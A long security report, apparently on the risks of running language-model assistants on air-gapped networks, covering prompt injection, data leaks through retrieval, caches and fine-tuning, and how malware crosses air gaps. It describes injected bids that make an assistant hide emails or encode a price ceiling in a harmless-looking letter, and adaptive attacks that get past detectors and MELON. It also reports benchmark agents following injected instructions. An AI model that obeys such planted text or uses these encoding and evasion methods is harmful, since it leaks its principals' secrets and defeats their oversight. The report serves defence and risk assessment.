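An injected instruction can do more damage if the assistant can change records. It could mark a rival's safety certificate as expired or replace the bank details on file for another supplier. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that also had to stay hidden from the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant for any urgent emails. A fake marketing email instructs the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline. An air gap would make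 no difference, because both the tool and the record are internal. An assistant that can only draft text, with no permission to write to any database, does not carry this risk.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark, contains 56 attacks on agents that work through a computer's command line. Eleven are designed to get data out, and the other 45 to corrupt data, gain extra privileges, disable safeguards or plant untrustworthy software. Some of those 45 would also need a connection, for instance to download a program, but many would work on an isolated machine. The mix reflects the choices of the people who built the benchmark and is weak evidence of which attacks criminals prefer.

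Confidential figures can also leave the isolated network if a person carries them out. Suppose the buyer asks the assistant to draft a letter to the supplier with questions about its bid, in which the supplier has hidden an instruction to include the highest price the manufacturer would accept. The model might state the ceiling of €41.80 per part openly, and a hurried buyer might not notice. The instruction could also tell the model to disguise the figure, for example by asking whether the supplier could deliver 4,180 parts in the first quarter. The supplier would know how to read that number, but the buyer would see only a harmless-looking letter, approve it, copy it off the isolated network and send it.

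The air gap has worked as defined here, since data crossed it only by hand and under a person's control, but that person didn't know what the data was. The careful version of the attack is harder for the model, which has to follow an odd instruction precisely while writing a normal letter, and a small model might well fail. But the bidder only has to write one paragraph, and a failed attempt may look like just a strange sentence in a draft.

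A bidder can't see the assistant's instructions, doesn't know what else will be in the prompt, and usually gets one try per tender. If the manufacturer uses an open-weight model, the bidder can partly compensate by downloading the same weights, writing a plausible set of instructions and price files, and rehearsing until the attack works. It would have to know or guess the model, and an attack that works in rehearsal may fail against the real set-up. David C suggests that defenders watch for failed tool calls, because attackers will probably need several attempts to refine their method, but rehearsals on the bidder's own machine won't appear in the manufacturer's logs.

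### Internal databases and outside authors

Nowak and colleagues regard the data in a hospital's internal databases as trusted, which treats where a text is stored as evidence of who wrote it. The EchoLeak email was also stored internally, in the employee's mailbox, when Copilot retrieved it. A hospital's records contain referral letters from family doctors, discharge reports from other clinics, and forms and messages from patients. These texts become part of the internal database when someone scans or imports them, and an agent that summarises a patient's history has to read them.

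The claim is sound for some data. Laboratory values and diagnostic codes sit in fixed fields, and a field that accepts only a number cannot hold an instruction. An agent that reads only these fields, or only notes by the hospital's own staff, is much harder for an outsider to attack. Outsiders also have weaker motives in a hospital than in a tender. Most referring doctors have no reason to manipulate the software, although a patient who wants a particular prescription or a sick note might try. So the risk is probably lower at Bonn than at the manufacturer, but mainly because fewer authors have anything to gain.

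Nowak and colleagues also count on the firewall to block outbound traffic if an agent obeys an unexpected command. This would keep an injected agent from sending records out of the hospital, but not from leaving an allergy out of a summary or moving an appointment. If an agent that writes to the record copies an injected sentence into its own summary, the next agent finds that sentence in a document written inside the hospital. To prevent this, the software would have to track where each passage originally came from. Reddy and Gujral recommend such tracking for Copilot, so that a text's origin determines what the assistant may do with it.

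### How often injection succeeds

Nguyen and colleagues tested 19 models on 40 jobs, such as repairing software, organising files or setting up a server. They hid their attacks in places an agent would come across while working, including file names, configuration files and the output of other programs. They then used another language model to judge, from the record of each run, whether the injected text had influenced what the agent did, not counting cases where the agent only noticed or quoted the text.

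Across 26,220 runs without added defences, the average success rate of the attacks was 19.6%. An automatic check for physical traces, such as a changed file, put the rate at 15.4%. The agents ran in isolated containers with restricted outbound traffic, which limited the harm they could do but did not stop them from following the attacker's instructions.

Seven of the models were open-weight, with between 3 and 32 billion weights, small enough for an organisation to run on modest hardware. Their rates ranged from 10.4% for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B to 29.9% for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and averaged about 20%, close to the average for all 19 models. Size did not reliably help, since the larger Llama and Gemma models did better than the smaller ones but the larger Qwen models did worse.

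OpenAI's GPT-5, a far more capable model, followed the attacker's instructions in 26.3% of runs. It often mistook the injected instruction for a necessary step and carried it out along with the user's request. It completed the user's request in 94% of attacked runs, so users who judged the agent by whether their work got done would have had little reason to complain. Open refusals were rare, at no more than 1% for any model.

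The lowest of these rates, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from runs that a spending limit had cut short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading it as resistance. The judging model agreed only moderately with human judges and tended to miss successful attacks. The software around the model also greatly affects the results. When the researchers replayed 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22% worked again. The 20% is not a reliable estimate for the bid assistant either, because an agent with free use of the command line is very different from an assistant that drafts recommendations. The results do suggest that injection works often enough on models of this class for the manufacturer to plan for it.

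Some simple defences appeared to help. On a set of jobs and attacks chosen because the agents were especially vulnerable, 58.2% of attacks succeeded without a defence. Explicit warnings in the prompt against injected instructions reduced this to 14.3%. Two guard models, separate models that screen text for harmful content, reduced it only to about 44%. Rewording the incoming text was unreliable and made two of the agent models easier to attack.

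Such results are limited because the attacks were fixed in advance. A real attacker who learns that the prompt contains a warning will write something that gets around it. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. In their main automated method, a language model proposes attack texts, software tries them on the defended system and scores the results, and the most promising texts become the starting point for the next round. They also used reinforcement learning, which trains the attacking model on its successes, and a contest with more than 500 human participants.

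Attack success rates for most of the 12 defences were originally reported as near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences change only the prompt. One puts special marks around parts of the text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted passage. Fixed attacks succeeded against these as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. More than 90% of attacks got past three of the four detectors tested, and 71% got past the best one. Models trained to resist injection did no better, and the attack success rate against one of them rose from 2% to 96%.

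Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a harmless request to summarise, and raises an alarm if the model calls the same tools again. The automated search got past MELON in 76% of cases without any knowledge of how it worked. Once the attacking model had a description of the defence, it wrote instructions telling the target to act normally whenever it was summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%. On a selected set of scenarios, the human participants together broke all of them, while the automated search broke 69%.

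Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and repeated access to the defended system. Against the detectors, the attackers also saw a confidence score after each try. The 95% figure is therefore the result of a long search, not the chance that a bidder's first attempt works. Even so, it means that a vendor's near-zero figure from a fixed list of attacks is almost worthless as evidence that a system can withstand a determined supplier. Detectors may still be worth installing, as Nasr and colleagues say, because they stop low-effort attacks.

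Dziemian and colleagues measured how often single attempts succeeded in a public competition, where 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models of late 2025. About 3% succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw the conversation before they wrote their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so the researchers regard the results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. The test was strict in one respect, because in most scenarios an attack that showed in the model's final response counted as a failure. Even at a 0.5% success rate, about 140 independent attempts give an even chance of at least one success. One supplier is unlikely to submit that many tenders but could easily rehearse that many attempts.

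The newest models resist prompt injection considerably better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful attack on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October 2026 figure for GPT-6 Sol as 97.13% robustness against indirect injection, which means nearly 3% of attacks still succeeded.

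This is strong progress, and it weakens the argument that the missing boundary must lead to high failure rates in all models. It isn't a guarantee, because even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, seeing no failures would be compatible with failure in about 2% of similar scenarios. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built on office workflows, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider, among them Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them.

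Most air-gapped organisations can't use these models because they can't download the weights. The reported rates can also depend on safeguards that the supplier runs around the model. VentureBeat reports that adaptive attacks on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts, and that Anthropic's safeguards reduced this to 2.09%. A manufacturer that downloads an open-weight model gets only the weights, and has to build or buy any safeguards between the model and the bids it processes.

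## How confidential data leaks between people inside the boundary

An air gap keeps data away from outsiders, but it doesn't limit what people with access to the isolated network can see. Few organisations trust all their staff with all their data. At the manufacturer, for example, the sales department isn't allowed to see what human resources (HR) plans to pay each employee. File servers and databases enforce such rules by checking a person's permissions whenever they open a file or record. An assistant can undo this protection because it opens files on people's behalf and writes new text that carries no permissions.

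### Retrieval and file permissions

Most document systems attach an access control list to each file, naming the people and groups who may open it. To let an assistant search the files, indexing software splits them all into passages and stores an embedding of each passage, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the developers don't copy the access lists into the index, it has no record of who may read each passage.

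Suppose HR keeps a spreadsheet of next year's pay rises. A sales employee preparing for a salary talk asks the assistant what rises the company plans for the sales team. The retrieval software searches for passages close in meaning to the question and adds the relevant rows of the spreadsheet to the prompt. The model replies that one colleague will get 6% and everyone else 2%. The employee asked an honest question and never opened the file, so the file server's records show only a routine read by the indexing software.

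To prevent this, the retrieval software has to search with the employee's current permissions. If HR removes someone from an access list on Monday and the index copies the lists only on Sunday nights, that person can still search the files for six more days. The software can avoid the delay by checking the live list for every question.

No permission check helps if the access list is wrong. Perhaps someone shared the spreadsheet with the whole company three years ago so that a payroll contractor could open it. The sales employee then has permission, and until now the file was private only because it was hard to find. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) cites a November 2024 news report that customers of Microsoft's Copilot had found it could let them read HR documents and chief executives' emails. An organisation has to find such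 files before it indexes them, for instance by starting with folders whose owners have confirmed who should have access.

The timing of the permission check also matters, because once a passage is in the prompt, nothing reliably keeps its content out of the response. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems. In one study, software that fetched the best matches before checking permissions exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. In another, the database enforced permissions as part of the search, and leakage between separate groups of users fell from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. The two results can't be compared directly because their starting points are so different, but both support checking permissions early.

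Output filters are a weak substitute because they check only wording. Liu and colleagues tested one that blanked out text copied from protected documents. It eliminated long copied passages, but an attacker who could ask three questions and adapt them still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from an 8-billion-weight model. Bhatt and colleagues add that a filter for patterns such as account numbers can't detect whether a response draws on a document the user isn't allowed to read. For example, "Sales gets 2%" may be confidential, but it contains no pattern that such a filter would match.

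Language models aren't accurate enough to make the permission decision either. *ARBITER* (2025) describes a locally run filter that judges whether a person's role allows access to a document. The filter was right 85% of the time, and its developers say it is not ready for deployment. According to Liu and colleagues, a simple fixed filter scored better in the same test. Another filter, meant to recognise confidential projects, caught only about 74% of cases when users didn't name the project.

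Databases need finer checks than documents. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends checking the user's access to the person or company in question, the area of business and the individual fields. A buyer might be allowed to see a supplier's past prices but not the maximum the manufacturer would pay. These checks should run outside the model and before the query. They must also run before the assistant asks any follow-up question. If an employee asks about "the Weber case" and the assistant offers a choice between a warranty claim and a disciplinary hearing, it has already revealed that there is a hearing.

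People other than the person asking may also receive the assistant's response. For example, an HR manager who has the assistant draft a message to the sales team may have permission to read the pay spreadsheet when the recipients don't. Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose that retrieval use only documents that everyone in the exchange has permission to open, unless the author expressly agrees to an exception. This rule would also keep the disguised price out of the letter to a supplier, because the supplier has no permission to read the price file. But the assistant would have far fewer documents to use when drafting anything for outsiders.

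### Histories, logs and indexes

Even if retrieval follows every permission, the system creates new copies of what it retrieves. When the HR manager asks about pay rises, the chat software saves the question and the response, and the monitoring software may log the whole prompt, including the spreadsheet rows.

These copies don't inherit the spreadsheet's access list. An administrator looking for a fault can read the rows in the log, and so can a developer reusing old prompts to test a new model. A stolen password for the chat page gives access to months of someone's questions, which may be more revealing than any single file.

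The organisation can reduce the problem by logging less. It can diagnose most faults from a record of who sent a request, when, which documents the software retrieved and what error occurred, without storing the text of the chat. Some text is still worth keeping, because investigating a suspected prompt injection requires it. That text needs its own access list and a deletion date, such as Bonn's 30-day limit on chats. The deletion date has to apply to backups too, because otherwise a chat deleted after 30 days is still readable in a backup kept for a year.

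The search index holds another copy of the confidential text. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in retrieval systems, warns that weak login rules or wrong permission settings on the database can expose the stored passages and their embeddings. An attacker can train a model to turn the embeddings back into text. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which text reconstructed from unprotected embeddings scored 83 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording that runs from 0 to 100. Encrypting the embeddings in a way that still allowed searching reduced the score to 12. In a different test, on clinical notes, a standard reconstruction tool recovered almost nothing even without protection, but only because it handled medical language poorly, so the result doesn't show that clinical embeddings are safe.

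Deleting an entry from an index may also fail to erase it. Some search software only marks the entry as deleted, so its embedding can still be turned back into text until someone rebuilds the index. An organisation that has to erase a former employee's records should schedule a rebuild, or encrypt the entries and discard the old keys.

### Shared memory and shared caches

Some agents keep notes from one conversation and add them to later prompts. This saves users from repeating themselves, but it can expose confidential information if several people share the notes. For example, an HR manager might tell the agent that the company will close its Leipzig office in March, and the agent saves this as a note. A week later, a salesperson asks for help with a plan for customers in Leipzig, and the software adds the note to the prompt.

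The remedy is to record who may read each note and check this before the search ranks the notes by relevance. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) found that, without permission checks, forbidden notes ended up in 82% of 100,000 prompts. This percentage depends on how many forbidden notes the test contained, so it isn't an estimate for real offices. Two designs that checked permissions before ranking put no forbidden notes into 200,000 prompts, as their construction guarantees. They also found more of the notes that users were allowed to see, presumably because forbidden ones no longer took up space in the results.

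A filter between the search and the prompt also kept out all forbidden notes, and in this test it let through as many permitted ones. So a check after retrieval can work if it finishes before the model receives anything. But it could leave a user with too few notes if most of the search results were forbidden.

Caches leak less, and less obviously. As with hosted services, a fast response can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 audit of hosted services and distinguishes caches for one user, one organisation and everyone. At least five providers made changes after hearing of the results, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. A cache shared within one organisation can still leak information from people who know things their colleagues shouldn't,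 such as the chief executive, but Gu and colleagues consider this risk slight.

An isolated server with one shared cache can leak information between its users. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, notes that three widely used inference programs identify cached text only by its content, regardless of who sent it. On a 7-billion-weight model, the first token of a response took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 with it, a difference that an ordinary user can measure. An employee who knows the standard form of HR's prompts could therefore time a response to check whether someone had recently asked about a particular colleague. According to *CacheSolidarity* (2026), how well this works depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the load on the server and the hardware.

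The control is to give each user a separate cache by mixing a secret value for that user into the label under which the server stores the text. At least one common inference program, vLLM, already has a setting for this. With separate caches, the server has to process the company's standing instructions again for each user. Addagada estimates that sharing the instructions and separating only the private text after them would keep about 93% of the speed benefit, but tested the protection only in simulation.

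A different kind of cache stores finished responses and reuses them when someone asks a similar question. If the HR manager and the salesperson share it, the salesperson may receive the manager's response without timing anything. A secret value in the label doesn't prevent this, because the software looks for similar meaning rather than an exact match. Such caches need a separate index for each user, or for each group with the same permissions.

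### Memorisation in fine-tuned models

A model specialised by fine-tuning on an organisation's records can repeat parts of them to anyone allowed to query it, including people who aren't allowed to open the original files. Researchers distinguish two attacks. In extraction, the attacker gets the model to output text from its training data, for example by typing the words that come before a salary figure and letting the model continue. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the training data. This alone can be damaging if, for example, the model was trained on disciplinary files.

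Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how extraction depends on repetition. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small models, each between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that came before an address or number and checked whether the response contained that address or number. The table shows the share they extracted.

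| Model | Weights | Seen once | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times | 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 0% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 billion | 0.8% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1 billion | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 1 billion | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

Ten or twenty repetitions are not unusual in business records, where a supplier's contact may appear in hundreds of emails. The near-zero rates in the first column can also understate the risk. With training settings chosen separately for each model, Gemma-3-1B output an average of 29.8% of the items it had seen only once, though the figure varied widely between runs. The experiment also trained the models to pick out personal data and output it, which probably made extraction easier than training for another task would have.

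*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz et al., 2026) studied a case where the task didn't require personal data in the output. The researchers trained models to write follow-up plans from 26,306 discharge reports of a Munich hospital, with patients' names only in the input. Given the preceding text and the first letter of a name, a model with 1 billion weights completed the name correctly 91 times, covering 15 different names. Before fine-tuning, it had completed 25 correctly, also covering 15 names, so part of this was guessing. Repetition explained less than 24% of the variation in how often names came out, so counting duplicates is a poor way to predict which patients are at risk. It worked well for the planted phone numbers.

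The type of text strongly affects how much of it a model memorises. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) trained a 1.4-billion-weight model on a million short passages in a single pass. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. The model memorised 0.015% of passages from ordinary web pages and 4.6% of passages from the emails of Enron, the collapsed energy company. Much of the memorisation in emails comes from duplicated and templated text, so many of these passages may be harmless. In another family of models, with between 0.5 and 14 billion weights, a tenfold increase in size multiplied the memorisation rate by about 2.5 to 6.8, depending on the text.

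Borkar and colleagues also built a tool that predicts which passages a model will memorise, so that an organisation can remove them before training. Inspecting the riskiest 1% of the data would have caught 95% of the memorised web text but only 7% of the memorised chatbot conversations. A company most needs the tool for its own messages, but these probably resemble the conversations more than the web text, so the tool would help less with them.

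Short matches can overstate memorisation, because a model may guess a predictable ending. According to *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), a 32-billion-weight model completed ten-token endings of Wikipedia passages outside its training data about 24% as often as those inside it. But guessing can't explain the high rates in the table, since the same models almost never produced phone numbers and addresses they had seen only once.

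Membership inference is also a poor guide to extraction. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, used it to pick the true continuation from 20 candidates. The best method chose correctly 51.2% of the time, compared with 50.8% for taking the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability. Noor and colleagues found that a test that could be very good at recognising training records was close to chance at predicting which secrets the model would output. An organisation that wants to know whether its model leaks training data has to try to extract it.

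### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the trained model. Take two sets of training data, D and D′, that differ in one record, and a randomised training method M. The method is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities may differ, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. Lower values mean stronger privacy.

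Suppose a model trained without an employee's record would output the employee's phone number by chance one time in a million. With ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001, the values that Noor and colleagues used, e^ε is about 148. Including the record in the training data can then raise the probability to at most 148 × 0.000001 + 0.00001, or about one in 6,300. This limit is useful for a number that is very hard to guess, but not for a secret that a model would guess 1% of the time anyway, because 148 times 1% is more than 100%.

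To achieve this, the training software works out how each record would change the weights, caps the size of that change and adds random noise. The noise is essential. When Noor and colleagues only capped the changes, LLaMA's extraction rate for items seen ten times fell from 64.4% to 2.2%, but stayed at 100% for items seen 50 times. When they also added noise, they extracted none of the planted items from any of the four models in 9,600 attempts.

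This result is better than the guarantee, which covers only a single record. If the same phone number appears in two records, ε doubles, and the limit in the example rises from one in 6,300 to more than 2%. With three records, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer rules anything out. The protection for items seen 50 times has therefore been shown only against the attacks tested, and a stronger attack might do better. Bhatt and colleagues raise this as an objection to differential privacy in companies, where a secret such as a planned merger appears across a group of related documents. Protecting the whole group would take so much noise that the model would be of little use.

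The noise reduces accuracy considerably even at ε = 5. One task in Noor and colleagues' experiment was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gets about a third right. LLaMA's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 47.4%, and Gemma-2-2B's from 86.5% to 73.8%. With settings tuned for each model, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell less, from 87.2% to 79.2%. On the Munich discharge reports, Szep and colleagues found that differential privacy cut one measure of leakage by more than 60%, but training was unstable and results varied between runs.

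### Training on records or retrieving them

Bhatt and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document in its training data. Even if the model memorises those documents, it can't reveal anything from them that its users couldn't look up. Microsoft has built a version of the rule into Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on company data.

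The rule forces a trade-off between how many people can use a model and how many documents it can train on. A model for all the manufacturer's staff could train only on documents that everyone may read, such as product manuals and travel rules. A model trained on the pay files would be available only to people who may read all of them. One model per department is a workable compromise, although each model costs money to train and maintain.

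Permissions also change after training. If an HR manager moves to sales, the company can revoke their access to the HR model. Removing a document from the model is harder. If a former employee's records must be removed, the company has to retrain the model without them or try unlearning, which is further training meant to suppress particular content. Szep and colleagues found that unlearning and similar methods balanced privacy and performance more consistently than differential privacy did, but these methods reduce leakage without guaranteeing that the content is gone.

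With retrieval, the company can change a file's access list or delete the file, and the next search will no longer return it if the index is up to date. Copies may remain in chat histories, logs and the agent's notes, but the company can find and delete them. If a model was trained on the file, the company has no way to locate one person's salary in the weights and delete it.

Bhatt and colleagues argue that fine-tuning gives a model a better grasp of a specialised field than retrieval does, and it shortens prompts, which makes the system cheaper to run. These benefits don't require training on confidential data. The manufacturer could fine-tune its bid assistant on technical standards and on old recommendations with the names and figures removed, and leave the prices in a database that checks every buyer's permissions.

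## How data and attacks cross an air gap

An air-gapped assistant is of little use unless documents, updates or results can cross the gap. Organisations usually move them using data diodes (one-way hardware links), guards (devices that inspect what passes) or removable media such as USB drives. Nearly all publicly known attacks on air-gapped networks have used USB drives.

### Removable media

An employee receives a bid by email on an office computer, copies it onto a USB drive and plugs the drive into a machine on the isolated network. A careful organisation first scans every drive for malware on a separate computer.

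A USB drive can carry data both ways across the air gap. If malware is already running on the isolated side, it can copy the price files onto the drive that brought in Monday's bids, and the employee then carries them back to a computer with an internet connection. The manufacturer can avoid this by bringing files in on write-once discs and never letting those discs leave the isolated room. This works only if staff follow the rule every time, including on the day a tender closes.

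Malware scanning is also a poor defence against prompt injection, because it looks for harmful programs, and a paragraph telling the model to rank a bid first is only text. The manufacturer could convert each incoming page to an image, then extract the text with character recognition. This removes most hidden code, as well as white type on a white page, because the recognition software can't detect it. An instruction in ordinary black type, such as a made-up purchasing policy, would still reach the model.

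### One-way links

The simplest data diode is a fibre-optic cable with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The receiving side has no light source connected to the cable, so software there can't send anything back through the cable, even if an attacker controls the whole machine. A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but it relies on rules that someone can change.

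Most network software depends on replies. When one computer sends another a file, the receiver normally acknowledges each part, and the sender resends whatever was lost. A diode blocks these acknowledgements, so suppliers put an extra computer on each side. The outer one accepts the file as usual and transmits it across the diode, and the inner one reassembles it and passes it on.

The US Naval Research Laboratory designed the Network Pump, a device that lets acknowledgements travel back to the sender. This makes transfers more reliable, but an attacker who controls both sides can encode data by varying how long each acknowledgement is delayed, so a return path can leak data even if it carries no text.

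Organisations install diodes in either direction, depending on what they want to protect. A dam operator might use an outward diode so that the public can see the water level but nobody outside can send commands to the floodgates. The bid assistant needs an inward diode, which lets bids in without letting prices out. Strictly speaking, the assistant would then no longer have an air gap, because a cable would connect it to another network. But nobody could steal data over that cable, so an attack like EchoLeak would fail just as it does behind an air gap.

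The hostile bid would still get through a diode, which transmits pulses of light regardless of what they encode. The bidder doesn't need a reply from the machine to get a better ranking, and learns whether the attack worked when the manufacturer awards the contract. In one respect a diode may even be riskier than a USB drive, because it can import documents all day without anyone looking at them, whereas an employee who copies each bid by hand might notice something odd.

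An inward diode also provides no way to get the results out. The buyer can read them on a screen inside the isolated room, but will eventually need to send the supplier a letter, which has to leave the room.

### Guards and outgoing text

A guard sits between two networks and passes only data that meets its rules. Defence developers built the first guards in the late 1970s to release material from classified systems, and one early project sent outgoing email through a human reviewer. A basic firewall filters traffic mainly by address and type, but a guard examines the content. It may check a file's format, classification label or digital signature, or search the text for forbidden phrases. Developers try to keep the part that makes the decision small, so that outside experts can verify it and a fault elsewhere in the device can't let data bypass it.

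Guards work well on data in a fixed format. If only an eight-digit order number from a list of open orders may leave, the guard can check the number against the list. Ordinary prose is much harder to check. The guard can search a letter for the phrase "maximum price", or compare every figure in it with the price files, which will catch careless disclosures. It would probably miss the letter described earlier, in which a question about 4,180 parts stood for a ceiling of €41.80.

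Better filters can't fully solve this problem, because a writer can express the same message in many ways and the choice between them can carry data. The letter might say "ten" or "10", ask about delivery before or after the warranty, and open with or without thanks. Fourteen such two-way choices have 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations. If the ceiling is a whole number of cents up to €100, it has only 10,000 possible values, so each can have its own combination, and anyone who knows the code can read the ceiling from the letter. Every version is a normal letter, and the filter can't block letters for containing such choices because all letters contain them.

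A small language model following an injected instruction would probably get at least one of the fourteen choices wrong, but a malicious program that edited the letter after the model wrote it would not. This method is therefore more plausible for an attacker who already has software inside, for example brought in with the model files, than for an ordinary bidder.

The manufacturer could have separate software reword every outgoing letter. This would scramble many of the choices but leave the figures unchanged, so the question about 4,180 parts would get through. A human reviewer has a better chance of catching that question, if the reviewer knows the project and questions the unusual number. Neither the software nor the reviewer can certify that a letter contains no secret.

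A guard can limit how much information leaks. If it lets out only "accepted" or "rejected" for each bid, each message carries at most one bit, the amount of information in a choice between two options. An attacker would need at least fourteen such messages to get an arbitrary price out. More generally, a message with *k* permitted values carries at most log₂ *k* bits, provided that the guard also fixes the timing and order of the messages. For a page of free text, *k* is so large that the limit is of no practical use.

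### Break-ins since Stuxnet

Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in June 2010, is the best-known malware to have crossed an air gap. It had reached Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz in 2009, reportedly on a USB drive, and experts believe it did substantial damage to the country's nuclear programme. It exploited a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files, which let its code run without anyone deliberately starting a program. Stuxnet attacked integrity and could do its damage without sending anything back across the gap.

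Agent.BTZ, a spying program, infected US military computers in 2008. In the Russian news report *Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек*, Antipov (2026) traces the affair to someone buying flash drives at a nearby kiosk and says the embarrassment lasted fourteen months. Researchers found ProjectSauron in 2016, after it had gone undetected for five years. On USB drives, it kept a section that Windows didn't display, apparently to move files between isolated and connected computers.

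The security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 toolkits for attacking air-gapped networks that were publicly known at the time. All of them attacked Windows, used USB drives to carry data across the gap, and were designed for some form of espionage. More than three quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on the Windows feature that starts programs automatically from a drive.

Most of the toolkits let an attacker work remotely. The attacker first infects an internet-connected computer, often through an email attachment. When someone plugs a USB drive into that computer, the malware adds code to the drive. After an employee takes the drive to the isolated network, the code runs, collects documents and hides them on the drive. Once the employee brings the drive back, the connected computer sends the documents to the attacker. ESET concluded that in the rarer cases without a connected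 computer, a collaborator on site must have carried the drive. About half of the toolkits could only bring data out, so the attacker could not send them new commands.

This record is surely incomplete. Security companies discover much of their malware through reports that their products send back to them, and an isolated computer sends none. Several of the toolkits ran for years before anyone noticed them, and three are known only from leaked documents. Other methods may have gone unnoticed, but the ones investigators found are very similar, even in toolkits built 15 years apart.

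TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that a group known as GoldenJackal later stole sensitive information from European governments' air-gapped systems on at least three occasions, again using USB drives.

In December 2025, the security company Zscaler discovered a campaign by APT37, a hacking group backed by North Korea. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes two of the group's tools. One hides the user's files on a USB drive and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names, so anyone who tries to open one on another computer infects that computer. The other uses a folder disguised as the Windows recycle bin to carry commands in and stolen files out. Park does not identify any isolated network that the group got into, so it is unclear how often the tools have succeeded.

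In September 2026, Japan's army announced that a member had brought an infected USB drive into a regional headquarters. Staff used it from April 2024, including on systems isolated from the internet, and nobody detected the malware until February 2025. Army rules banned privately supplied drives and required a virus check at every use, but the headquarters registered the drive as equipment during the response to an earthquake, and staff skipped the checks. These details come from 三村 (2026), *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明 正規調達を経ず機密系システムで使用、入手経路は特定できず*.

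The defence ministry says that this malware only copied itself and could not steal data, and that investigators found no spread to other systems. *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks* (Cluley, 2026) summarises an earlier, more alarming Nikkei Asia investigation, based on leaked documents, which described counterfeit drives linked to Chinese hacking operations. The ministry has not confirmed any link to China, and the investigation could not establish where the drive came from. *Japan launches nationwide USB security review after military malware incident* (Nakanishi, 2026) reports that, before these findings, the government had decided to survey local authorities' use of USB devices nationwide.

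In most of these cases, the person who carried the drive was moving files as part of the job and probably had no idea anything was wrong. The employee who takes bids to the manufacturer's isolated network does the same job, with files emailed by companies the manufacturer may hardly know. The language-model server may well run Linux, for which ESET found no such malware, but the computers buyers use to read the results probably run Windows.

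So the manufacturer should first secure its handling of drives. It can buy them itself, check them at every use, stop programs from starting automatically, and use separate drives for bringing files in and taking them out. Separating the drives would interrupt the return journey that most of the spying toolkits depended on. None of these measures would have kept Stuxnet from doing damage once it was inside.

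### Sound, heat and radio

Researchers have also shown that malware can get data out of an isolated computer without a drive or cable, by making it emit a signal that a nearby device picks up. *RAMBO* (2024), which demonstrates a radio signal from a computer's memory, groups these methods into sound, light, heat and electromagnetic emissions. These methods attract a lot of attention because they work even when the air gap is physically perfect.

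Covert channels, which send data across an air gap through signals such as heat, sound or light, are hard to use because the attacker must already have malware on the isolated computer and there must be a receiver close by. *LED-it-GO* (2017) gives approximate ranges of 40 centimetres for heat, 5 to 10 metres for radio and 15 metres for sound, while a blinking light needs a line of sight. In *SPECTER*, Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) describe an even more restrictive method, in which malware sends data by controlling a computer's USB power. They read the signal from a phone charging at the computer, from the visible behaviour of a USB device such as a mouse, or with a radio antenna that touched the cable. The malware needed administrator rights, and sending data could produce notifications or interrupt the device, which a person at the desk might notice.

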